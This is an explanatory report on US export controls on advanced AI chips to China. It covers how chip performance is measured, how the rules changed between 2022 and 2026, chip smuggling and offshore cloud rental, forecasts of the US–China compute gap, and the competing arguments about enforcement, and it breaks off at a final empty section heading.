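# Chip smuggling and offshore cloud rental: how far they undercut US controls on AI chips

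## What the chip controls forbid, and two ways around them

US export controls bar companies from sending the most powerful AI chips to China without a government licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these rules in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the policy amounts to compute denial, which means keeping a rival from getting enough advanced chips to match one's own AI development. Smugglers have worked against the policy by moving controlled chips into China through third countries, and Chinese companies have done so by renting remote access to the same kinds of chip in data centres outside China.

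### Why the chips matter

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, and a graphics processor, or GPU, can do many of these calculations at once. No single chip is fast enough, so developers split the work across thousands of linked chips. Running the finished model for users takes additional chips.

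A company with a modest number of chips can still fine-tune an existing model, which means adapting it to its own purposes. Training a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes far more chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly had remote use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan judges that these were enough for fine-tuning but orders of magnitude too few for training a frontier model.

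American companies design nearly all of the best chips. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs on the open market, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Nvidia has also spent close to two decades building the software that most AI programmers use with its processors, which makes it hard to switch to other chips. The controls further handicap Chinese designers, especially Huawei. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a Chinese firm that uses US software to design a chip of the controlled class needs a BIS licence before sending the design files to an outside manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan.

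TSMC also manufactures most of the American designs, so many controlled chips never enter the United States. BIS regulates them through the "foreign direct product" rule, which applies US export law to a chip made abroad if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment.

### How the rules measure a chip

A rule against "powerful" chips needs a number. The one in force is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as

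TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 and why the speed on a datasheet usually includes the doubling already. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied.

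Nvidia's H100, the industry's benchmark chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest treatment. Multiplying by bit length prevents a designer from changing a chip's score merely by quoting a different number format. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the formats give different scores, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

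A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The 2023 rule adds a second test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the full control if its density is 5.92 or more. Density roughly tracks how modern a chip is, so the test catches small new chips but not large old ones. Splitting a processor into pieces does not avoid the controls because, as CSET points out, BIS adds up everything on one circuit board.

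To compare chips across generations, researchers use a related unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the number of H100s with the same total processing speed. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, bases the conversion on 8-bit operations. It counts 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as 126 H100e, which puts a single A100 at about 5,000 TPP, barely over the control threshold. A Blackwell B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, so INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be somewhat under 6,000 H100e if they were all B200s. The American developer xAI had roughly 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, so Tan's "orders of magnitude" looks fair.

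The H100e unit measures arithmetic speed but not memory, which often limits how fast a trained model can respond to users. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and considerably more memory, yet each counts as one H100e.

### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (7 October 2022) required a licence to export the listed chips to China, re-export them there from another country, or transfer them between holders inside China. BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them by default. The agency cited China's military modernisation, including the design and testing of nuclear weapons, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens as its reasons, but the licence requirement covered commercial buyers as well as military ones.

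That first rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia lawfully designed versions for China that exchanged data too slowly to be covered. In response, on 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density. It also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, where BIS saw a risk that buyers would pass chips on to China.

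The 2023 rule also made licensing depend, for the first time, on where a buyer has its headquarters. A seller anywhere in the world now needed a licence if it knew that a party to the deal, or that party's ultimate parent, had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which includes China. CSET says BIS would probably refuse an H100 sale to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but probably approve the same sale to a Saudi-based subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company. BIS was concerned that Chinese firms might otherwise set up their own data centres abroad and continue training there. The rule did not restrict renting from somebody else's data centre. BIS only asked the public what further regulation might be warranted and how a cloud provider could tell that a customer was developing a large model. CSET expected BIS to take up the matter within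 about a year, but it took three years.

In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this left companies unsure which parts still applied, including those that restated older BIS guidance. BIS did not formally rescind most of the text until November 2026.

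Meanwhile, the rules for individual chips changed repeatedly. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 thresholds, and it sold well in China until the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025. The US government lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the H20, according to Epoch AI.

The larger reversal came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000, more than four times the 4,800 threshold,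 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay US customers' orders and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American users have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China or seven other places.

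The opening covered only exports from the United States to users in China. Re-exports from third countries and sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad still faced a presumption of denial, so by early 2026 a Chinese company had a better chance of buying an H200 for use in Shanghai than in Frankfurt. The 2023 rule had been milder in places toward operations abroad, since CSET read it as promising case-by-case review for, say, a Tencent subsidiary in Germany.

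### Smuggling, offshore rental and licensed sale

In public debate about the controls, people tend to conflate three ways Chinese developers get American computing power. The three differ in their legal status and in what the US government could do about them.

Smuggling means physically moving controlled chips into China in breach of US export rules. It generally starts with diversion, which means sending a chip to a place or user other than the one declared. A server moved from its declared address to a warehouse in a third country has been diverted, but it counts as smuggled only if it goes on to China. Epoch AI notes that selling the chips inside China is not illegal there, and a fairly open market has developed as a result.

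In offshore rental, a Chinese-headquartered firm uses chips in a data centre outside China over a network. The rules left this largely unrestricted because they governed shipments and purchases, and no chip crosses a border when an engineer in Shanghai sends a program to a data centre in Indonesia and gets the results back. Tan argues that BIS could have closed the gap for foreign data centres earlier by attaching conditions on remote use to the chips' export licences, but chose not to. BIS had few ways to close it for data centres in the US, since a sale from one US company to another is not an export. Rental was still subject to sanctions lists and to end-use controls, which restrict items by their purpose rather than their destination.

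BIS imposed a licence requirement on large-scale rental in November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". Rental before the rule is usually considered mostly legal, but BIS may yet dispute parts of that interpretation.

A licensed sale is US policy rather than a way around the controls, though it may narrow the gap between the two countries as much as a smuggled shipment of the same size. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the H200 decision in a bureau press release, arguing that such sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Better enforcement would not resolve disagreement with that policy. The H20s that Nvidia sold before April 2025 were also allowed under US policy, which did not then require a licence for them.

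Suppose that in the spring of 2026 a Malaysian company buys an eight-H100 server for its data centre near Kuala Lumpur. In practice the seller needs no US licence, because BIS did not add Malaysia to the list of controlled destinations until November 2026 and no company headquartered in China is party to the deal.

In the smuggling case, the buyer tells the seller that the server will stay in Malaysia, then ships it to Shenzhen. That second shipment is a re-export to China, which requires a licence. Nobody has applied for one, and BIS would presumably have refused it. Anyone who knowingly takes part breaks US law.

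In the rental case, the server stays in its rack. A Chinese AI developer signs a contract with the Malaysian company, logs in from Beijing, uploads its data and trains its model. Before November 2026 this required no licence. But if the developer's own Malaysian subsidiary had bought the server, the seller would have needed a licence, which would have been refused by default. The two cases could involve the same machine, room and users, and differ only in who owns the hardware.

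Licensing a sale from Malaysia is difficult because of the presumption against re-exports, so an exporter in the United States applies instead to send a server identical to the smuggled one directly to a buyer in China. The H100's TPP of 15,800 is below the 21,000 limit. If the exporter can make the certifications, the laboratory confirms the specifications and BIS approves the application, the server can lawfully go to Shenzhen, where the smuggled one also went.

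The Malaysian company can cut off a tenant, while the US government has no practical way to recover a server from Shenzhen. The cases also count differently toward the compute gap, the ratio between the AI computing power available to US and to Chinese developers. The smuggled server and the licensed one each add eight H100e to China's side, whether analysts count by user or by location. The rented server adds eight by user but none by location, so two analysts with the same chip data can report different gaps.

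## Forecasts that export controls would hold a compute gap

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued its first chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained their aim in a speech published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. For years the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain key technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He gave no size or date for the lead, so the speech alone provides no standard for judging whether the policy succeeded.

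Others turned the goal into predictions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the October 2022 rules in *Seismic Shift* as an attempt to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" Chinese development. Much of the later argument about smuggling and rental depends on whether the controls were meant to slow that development or freeze it.

### Why the gap was supposed to widen

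Gregory Allen of CSIS set out most of the reasoning in October 2022 in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, and later writers added the rest.

AI models generally get better when developers train them with more compute. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, illustrates this with invented figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025): a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance, by perhaps a factor of four a year on Amodei's guess. But he expects developers to spend the savings on larger models, so a developer with few chips still trails a rival that has the same ideas and more chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs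 and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030.

China would then have to make its own chips, and Allen thought the rules would prevent that too. Critics had objected in September 2022 that a ban on Nvidia's best chips would hand the Chinese market to Chinese designers. Allen replied that the full policy also restricted chip-design software, chipmaking equipment, and the components for building that equipment. China's most advanced manufacturer, SMIC, had only just begun mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel. Newer estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* support this part of the argument. They put Huawei's production of AI compute at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. But the manufacturing controls also had gaps. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) cites reports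 that TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of controlled AI chip dies, the circuits at the heart of the chips, for Huawei.

Allen also expected the administration to hold its performance threshold constant while chips elsewhere improved. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, barely exceeds the 2023 threshold of 4,800 TPP, while the B200 exceeds it about eightfold. Nvidia's following generation, Rubin, would reach about twenty times the threshold if it performs as Romeo Dean projected in *Compute Forecast* (2025). A Chinese company that could buy only chips just under the limit would need about twenty of them to match one Rubin, and would have to power and connect them all.

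The threshold did not work this way for the first year, because the data-exchange test let Nvidia sell China the H800, which matched the H100's processing speed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s. According to RAND, the Commerce Department recognised the mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it. If it had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's computational performance. The argument also relies on the US government keeping the limit in place, but the government raised it for some sales in January 2026.

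Chips that China bought before the controls still work, but they meet a shrinking share of a frontier developer's needs. According to a RAND commentary reproduced on Longterm Wiki, China was still running data centres with tens of thousands of pre-restriction chips while American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. On this view, the real test of the controls would come when China needed to upgrade or expand its centres.

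A simple calculation shows how much the prediction depends on leaks. Suppose the United States has five times as much compute as China and its stock grows 2.25-fold a year, the rate Dean forecasts for the world as a whole. If China adds nothing, the ratio rises from 5 to about 25 in two years. If China adds the same number of chips every year, the ratio still rises eventually. If China's stock also grows 2.25-fold a year, the ratio stays at 5. To keep the ratio from rising, China's total compute from smuggling, rental, licensed sales and domestic production has to grow about as fast as the American stock.

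Allen expected the rules to need active enforcement. In 2015 the Obama administration had barred Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to China's military supercomputing centres, but the centres obtained them through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers. Allen warned that the 2022 rules did not cover Chinese-owned companies abroad. He imagined large Chinese cloud companies buying 10% more chips than they needed for dozens of foreign data centres and smuggling the surplus home. He also thought Congress was giving BIS far too little money to enforce the rules.

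### Forecasts with numbers

Amodei's essay contains the boldest dated forecast. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have that many chips. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might be able to make their lead last. Amodei considered well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting the chips. His company competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from the policy he recommends.

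Amodei's essay came out shortly after DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier. Press reports said DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth around $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had, and he expected the difference to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. He accepted that some of the chips had probably been smuggled. He wrote that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a smuggler could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. At DeepSeek's average of about $20,000 a chip, $10 billion would buy 500,000 chips. Amodei does not discuss offshore rental, and his reasoning does not apply to it, because a Chinese company had little need to hide a large rental contract while renting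 was mostly legal.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, allowed for both smuggling and offshore rental. Dean, who wrote its compute forecast, expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He estimated that China's four largest technology companies owned 9% of the stock at the end of 2024, and expected their share to fall to 8%. Counting chips by user instead of owner, he put China's share at 14%, falling to about 13%. The count by user includes half of all the chips owned outside the United States and China, because Dean thought Chinese companies were probably renting or smuggling many of the chips in Malaysia and Singapore. About a third of the compute he attributed to Chinese users in 2024 therefore came from chips owned in other countries.

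A follow-up post, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, puts the US share of the world's advanced chips in 2024 at about 75% and China's at about 15%, a split it treats as geographical. The group expected this five-to-one gap to stay roughly steady through 2027, even if China kept smuggling as successfully as before and made more chips of its own. The gap between the leading projects would be much smaller, because the scenario has China pool two-thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world's total, in one national effort, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%.

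Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a different prediction a year earlier. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that the controls had not put China out of the race. Chinese factories could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the technology behind the A100, and he thought this was good enough. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. He expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity over the previous decade as the United States had in total. He thought America's advantage would lie in its algorithms, which could be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, provided that China did not steal them. He acknowledged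 that nobody knew how many 7-nanometre chips China could make, and Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei suggests that his forecast is weakest on quantity.

| Forecast | Prediction | Number or date | Smuggling | Offshore rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, September 2022 | A goal: the largest possible lead in advanced chips | None | Only illicit acquisition in general | Not discussed |
| Allen, CSIS, October 2022 | The performance gap grows | None | A serious risk that needs more enforcement | Not discussed |
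| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness, 2024 | China can compete on compute | Within a few years | Not needed for the argument | Not needed for the argument |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Only the US and its allies have enough chips, if enforcement is good | Millions of chips in 2026–2027 | Tens of thousands of chips, not millions | Not discussed |
| Dean, April 2025 | China's share stays roughly constant | About 13% of world compute in 2027, by user | Continues in quantity | Included |

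### The strong claim and the weak one

These forecasts support two claims. The strong claim is that the controls preserve or widen a large compute gap, so that China cannot keep up at the frontier. The weak claim is that China has less compute than it would have had without the controls, and that the effect comes late. Large leaks could make the strong claim false even if the weak one is true.

Lennart Heim, who led RAND's research on compute, predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep far more total compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) presents the controls as a hindrance rather than an absolute barrier, and explains why they hurt a whole industry more than any single training run. A country with limited compute can still gather enough for one impressive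 model, but it will have more trouble serving that model to hundreds of millions of people, running thousands of experiments and supporting many companies at once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* likewise says that the controls constrain China's total training resources more than individual projects, and that they took full effect only in October 2023.

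If this is right, a strong Chinese model is poor evidence that the controls have failed. That also makes the weak claim hard to test, because nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls. Its defenders also don't usually say how late is too late.

The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought a little over six times as much new compute, mostly because they spent more. That may understate the role of the controls, because companies spend less when the chips they want are not for sale. Still, the controls explain only part of the compute gap, so some of it would likely remain if they failed.

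With mediocre enforcement, the group expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s and the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. It thought strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay China's chip independence until the late 2030s and preserve a strong American lead to 2035 and beyond.

### A threshold for smuggling, set in 2023

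Only one of the early studies stated in advance how much smuggling would undermine the controls. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote that the controls would be partly void if smugglers brought in more than 25,000 chips a year from either of Nvidia's two latest generations, then the A100 and H100. They called the figure somewhat arbitrary, but it matched an estimate of the number of A100s OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and they thought a yearly supply of that size could sustain at least one Chinese AI lab for the next five years or so.

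They then estimated how many chips smugglers could bring in during 2025 under two schemes. In one, shell companies in several countries place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. The central assumptions are that the number of distributors grows from 21 by a factor of 1.7, and that 60% of them sell to smugglers at any given time. Each of those distributors supplies three shell companies with 100 chips each per year, and about 2% of the chips get lost on the way. Multiplying these values gives about 6,300 chips, roughly four times the published central estimate of 1,500, which suggests the modelling is rough.

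The other scheme uses real cloud companies as fronts. Two companies each buy 8,000 chips a year directly from Nvidia or a server manufacturer, send 80% to China and keep the rest running for genuine customers in case anyone inspects. This yields about 14,000 chips. An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that the scheme sounded feasible and could go on for years unnoticed.

| Estimate for 2025 | Chips smuggled | 95% interval | Chance of more than 25,000 | Added cost per chip |
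|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 13% | 25% |
| Cloud-company fronts | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 33% | 3.2% |
| Overall judgement | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | about 20% | not given |

All of these figures apply only if people linked to the Chinese state, or at least tacitly endorsed by it, try to smuggle chips on a large scale and the United States adopts no new countermeasures. Grunewald and Aird said that their forecast without these conditions would be lower. The added costs are calculated as if smugglers only break even, so buyers might pay much more.

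Grunewald and Aird thought that buying the chips would be harder than moving them. By their figures, an Airbus A380 can carry about 550 eight-chip servers by weight. A million chips, a quantity that Amodei later suggested might be physically difficult to smuggle, would take about 230 flights. They estimated about a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of it passing 25,000 chips annually.

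Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to bring in only hundreds of chips in 2023, with a range from 25 to 5,000. Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the controlled versions. But Grunewald and Aird expected smuggling to grow, mainly because fixed thresholds would leave legal chips further and further behind and because more capable AI would make Chinese buyers willing to pay more. They also listed a smaller legal supply as a possible cause of the growth. Their report came out on 4 October 2023, and thirteen days later BIS announced the rule that ended sales of the H800.

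The threshold counts chips rather than computing power, so it has become looser with each generation. Twenty-five thousand A100s are about 8,000 H100e, while the same number of B200s is more than 60,000. Epoch AI's later median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 is far above the threshold on either conversion. But Amodei would not have regarded 25,000 smuggled chips as a failure, since he thought the controls were never designed to stop quantities of that size. The two standards reflect different ideas of what the policy is for. Smuggling 25,000 chips a year might keep one Chinese lab near the frontier of 2023, but it would do little to close a national gap of millions of chips.

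Grunewald and Aird left offshore use out of their test. They noted that Alibaba could legally build a data centre in Indonesia, fill it with H100s and train models there. The October 2023 rule restricted such purchases, but rental could still greatly increase China's share of the world's compute, counted by user, and none of the rented chips would count toward the 25,000.

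## Three readings of the leaks

By December 2026 hardly anyone in the debate still denied that controlled American chips had reached China in quantity, but people disagreed about what to conclude. Some take the leaks as proof that denying China compute cannot work, while others think the United States never seriously enforced the policy. A third view, which concerns only offshore rental, is that Washington gains something by allowing it, because the company renting out the chips can monitor its customers and cut off their access.

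### The case that denial fails

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known critic of the controls, but his argument did not originally involve smuggling. Droulers (2025), in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, quotes him on 17 May 2025 as saying that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and that nobody was going to carry one over a border in a backpack. Four days later, he nevertheless called export control "a failure", as Dyos reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (2025).

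Huang considered the controls a failure because of how China responded. He said they had given Chinese chip designers energy and government support, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of Biden's presidency. By his count, China has half the world's AI researchers, and he said they would use Chinese chips if they could not get enough of Nvidia's. By October he put Nvidia's share at zero, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025). In remarks reported by PC Gamer, he acknowledged that giving up the Chinese market may once have made sense, but he thinks the policy has "already largely backfired".

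In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Huang described the outcome he fears most, which is that the Chinese developer DeepSeek releases a model on Huawei's chips first. He said this would be "a horrible outcome for our nation", because a model tuned for Huawei's designs would put American hardware at a disadvantage. Patel objected that a model like DeepSeek's can run on anyone's chips, and Huang asked him to suppose that a future one did not. By August 2026 Nvidia was applying the same reasoning to offshore rental. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* quotes the company as warning that, after China, America "cannot afford to lose all of Asia next".

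Nvidia was slow to change its position on smuggling itself. In spring 2025 the AI developer Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in prosthetic baby bumps and alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales", Fortune reported. That July the *Financial Times* estimated that more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to China in about three months. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia again told the newspaper that it knew of no evidence of diversion, and the newspaper found no sign that the company had taken part in the sales or known of them. Nvidia also argued that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition" because it services only authorised ones, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Shortly before the 2026 Computex trade show, after prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan had brought smuggling cases, Huang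 publicly urged the server maker Super Micro to tighten its export compliance, Techstrong IT reported.

Huang conceded the point before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of something he had long denied. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that when Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having misled the public, he answered, "It was not a lie." He explained that he had believed one customer, Megaspeed of Singapore, was not diverting chips. That claim is much narrower than his claim in May 2025, which covered all diversion. He also told the senators that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into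 whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and an investigation does not prove diversion, but his knowledge of it is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that there was no evidence.

In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang calls diversion unacceptable and says that no company can stop it alone, but he has not argued that smuggling makes the controls pointless. Other critics do count smuggling against the policy. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, lists it among the reasons to doubt that the controls will work in the long run, along with uneven enforcement by allies, China's alternatives and the cost to American firms. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that China will pay whatever the controls add to its costs, especially for military and strategic uses, and can recover the money later through scale and manufacturing skill. The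 United States, meanwhile, has lost what could have been one of its largest markets, and may not win it back even if it lifts the controls. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, accepts that the controls gained time but thinks they also produced a Chinese industry independent of the West.

The combined argument is that the policy stops too few chips to hold China back but enough to create a protected market for Huawei. These claims are compatible but in tension. If Chinese developers could manage without American chips, they would not pay smugglers' prices for them or rent them through intermediaries in Malaysia. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Strong Chinese models are therefore weak evidence that China is self-reliant.

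Supporters of the controls also point to the hardware. In 2026 testimony, David Feith of the Hudson Institute said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still trails the H100 of 2022. Washington is also not entirely responsible for Nvidia's lost market share. Beijing has pushed its technology companies towards domestic chips and, by Tan's account, reacted tepidly when Trump offered the H200. Huang would answer that the controls caused Beijing's stance, and they probably did contribute to it. But the conflict is older than the 2022 rules, and an article from Brookings traces the American exit from China's AI chip market to 2019, when the first Trump administration moved against Huawei.

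### The case for better enforcement

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, draws the opposite lesson from the same hearing. In the council's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (5 December 2026), he calls the affair at minimum a "massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia, and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

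McGuire's argument is persuasive mainly because the gaps he describes are specific. Sellers could ship chips to Megaspeed without a licence because it was formally a Singaporean company. They can still sell chips within the United States to the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The government could close gaps like these by redrafting a rule or checking who owns a buyer. McGuire welcomes the November 2026 rule on rental and expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the limits on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

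Supporters of the policy also predicted the leaks, including Allen in 2022 and Grunewald and Aird in 2023. Epoch AI notes that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected in late 2023 that smuggling would grow. These writers had said what enforcement would require, and the government did not provide it. The leaks are therefore weaker evidence against the policy than if they had surprised its supporters.

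Some of the weakness in the controls was deliberate. According to The Next Web, the Commerce Department drafted a rule to curb chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand over fears of diversion, then shelved it. The administration also approved H200 sales to China while its own officials were saying that smugglers were moving the same chip. Both parties now say they want the leaks stopped. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, treated smuggling and remote access as equally intolerable in his opening remarks (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

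Critics doubt that the job can be done at all. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Huang told Scott that there were "sources of leakages" all along this chain (transcribed in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, Decoding Fox News, 2026). He has an interest in spreading the responsibility, but his description is accurate. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that BIS already struggles to police just hardware exports.

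Another problem with the enforcement argument is that no amount of leakage can disprove it, because each new leak becomes a reason to enforce harder. Grunewald and Aird's threshold of 25,000 chips a year did provide a test, but the policy's supporters have mostly not proposed a replacement. They could reasonably say that the real test began only in November 2026, but they should also say what result would change their minds.

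### The case for leaving rental open

Tan published the fullest account of the argument for rental in May 2026, six months before BIS restricted the practice. Tan infers that officials under Biden and Trump may have had a strategic reason for not acting sooner, but quotes no official who gave one.

On this reading, a Chinese company that trains on rented Nvidia chips stays reliant on American technology, and Washington could cut it off quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening. But Washington can cut off access only once. If it does so early, it gives up future leverage for a small immediate gain and encourages Beijing to speed up its own chipmaking.

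Renting may also let American intelligence see what Chinese developers are doing. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, but they are technically able to, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US providers about foreigners abroad.

China might also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need for magnets. The two governments suspended these measures for a year, but China still controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing. If foreign data centres had to vet every customer, they might also prefer Chinese chips. Tan admits that China currently has few to export, so this is a worry for later in the decade.

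Critics find it illogical to forbid selling a chip while allowing the same buyer to use it over the internet. Mike Lawler, the Republican sponsor of a House bill on remote access, calls rental the "weakest link" in the controls. Critics also dispute each of the supposed benefits.

The claim about visibility looks the weakest. The surveillance law that Tan cites applies to US cloud providers, and he thinks Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can collect less there. Customers also hide their identities. Documents reviewed by Bloomberg and described by The Next Web show Alibaba gaining access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean shell company controlled by a Cayman Islands entity and ultimately owned by Alibaba. BIS's enforcement arm did not begin listing the countries where Chinese firms rent chips until the summer of 2026. Intelligence agencies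 may have known more, but the agency in charge of the controls evidently had no clear view of the market.

Rental may also reduce American leverage. A Chinese company that can rent a Blackwell has less reason to make concessions for a licence to buy an H200. Tan reports the view that easy remote access helps explain Beijing's cool response to the H200 offer. If that is right, Washington would have to close the rental market before it could bargain over licensed sales.

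A Chinese developer that depends on American chips can still compete with American developers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread on. American model developers can then lose customers even while Nvidia keeps its own. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) had already listed Washington's ability to "lock in dependencies" among the assumptions in US AI policy that needed testing.

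The November 2026 rule used that leverage, at least over large-scale rental from foreign data centres. A revised version of the argument remains, in which Chinese companies would rent from American cloud providers on terms that Washington sets.

### Rhodium's two courses and a muddle

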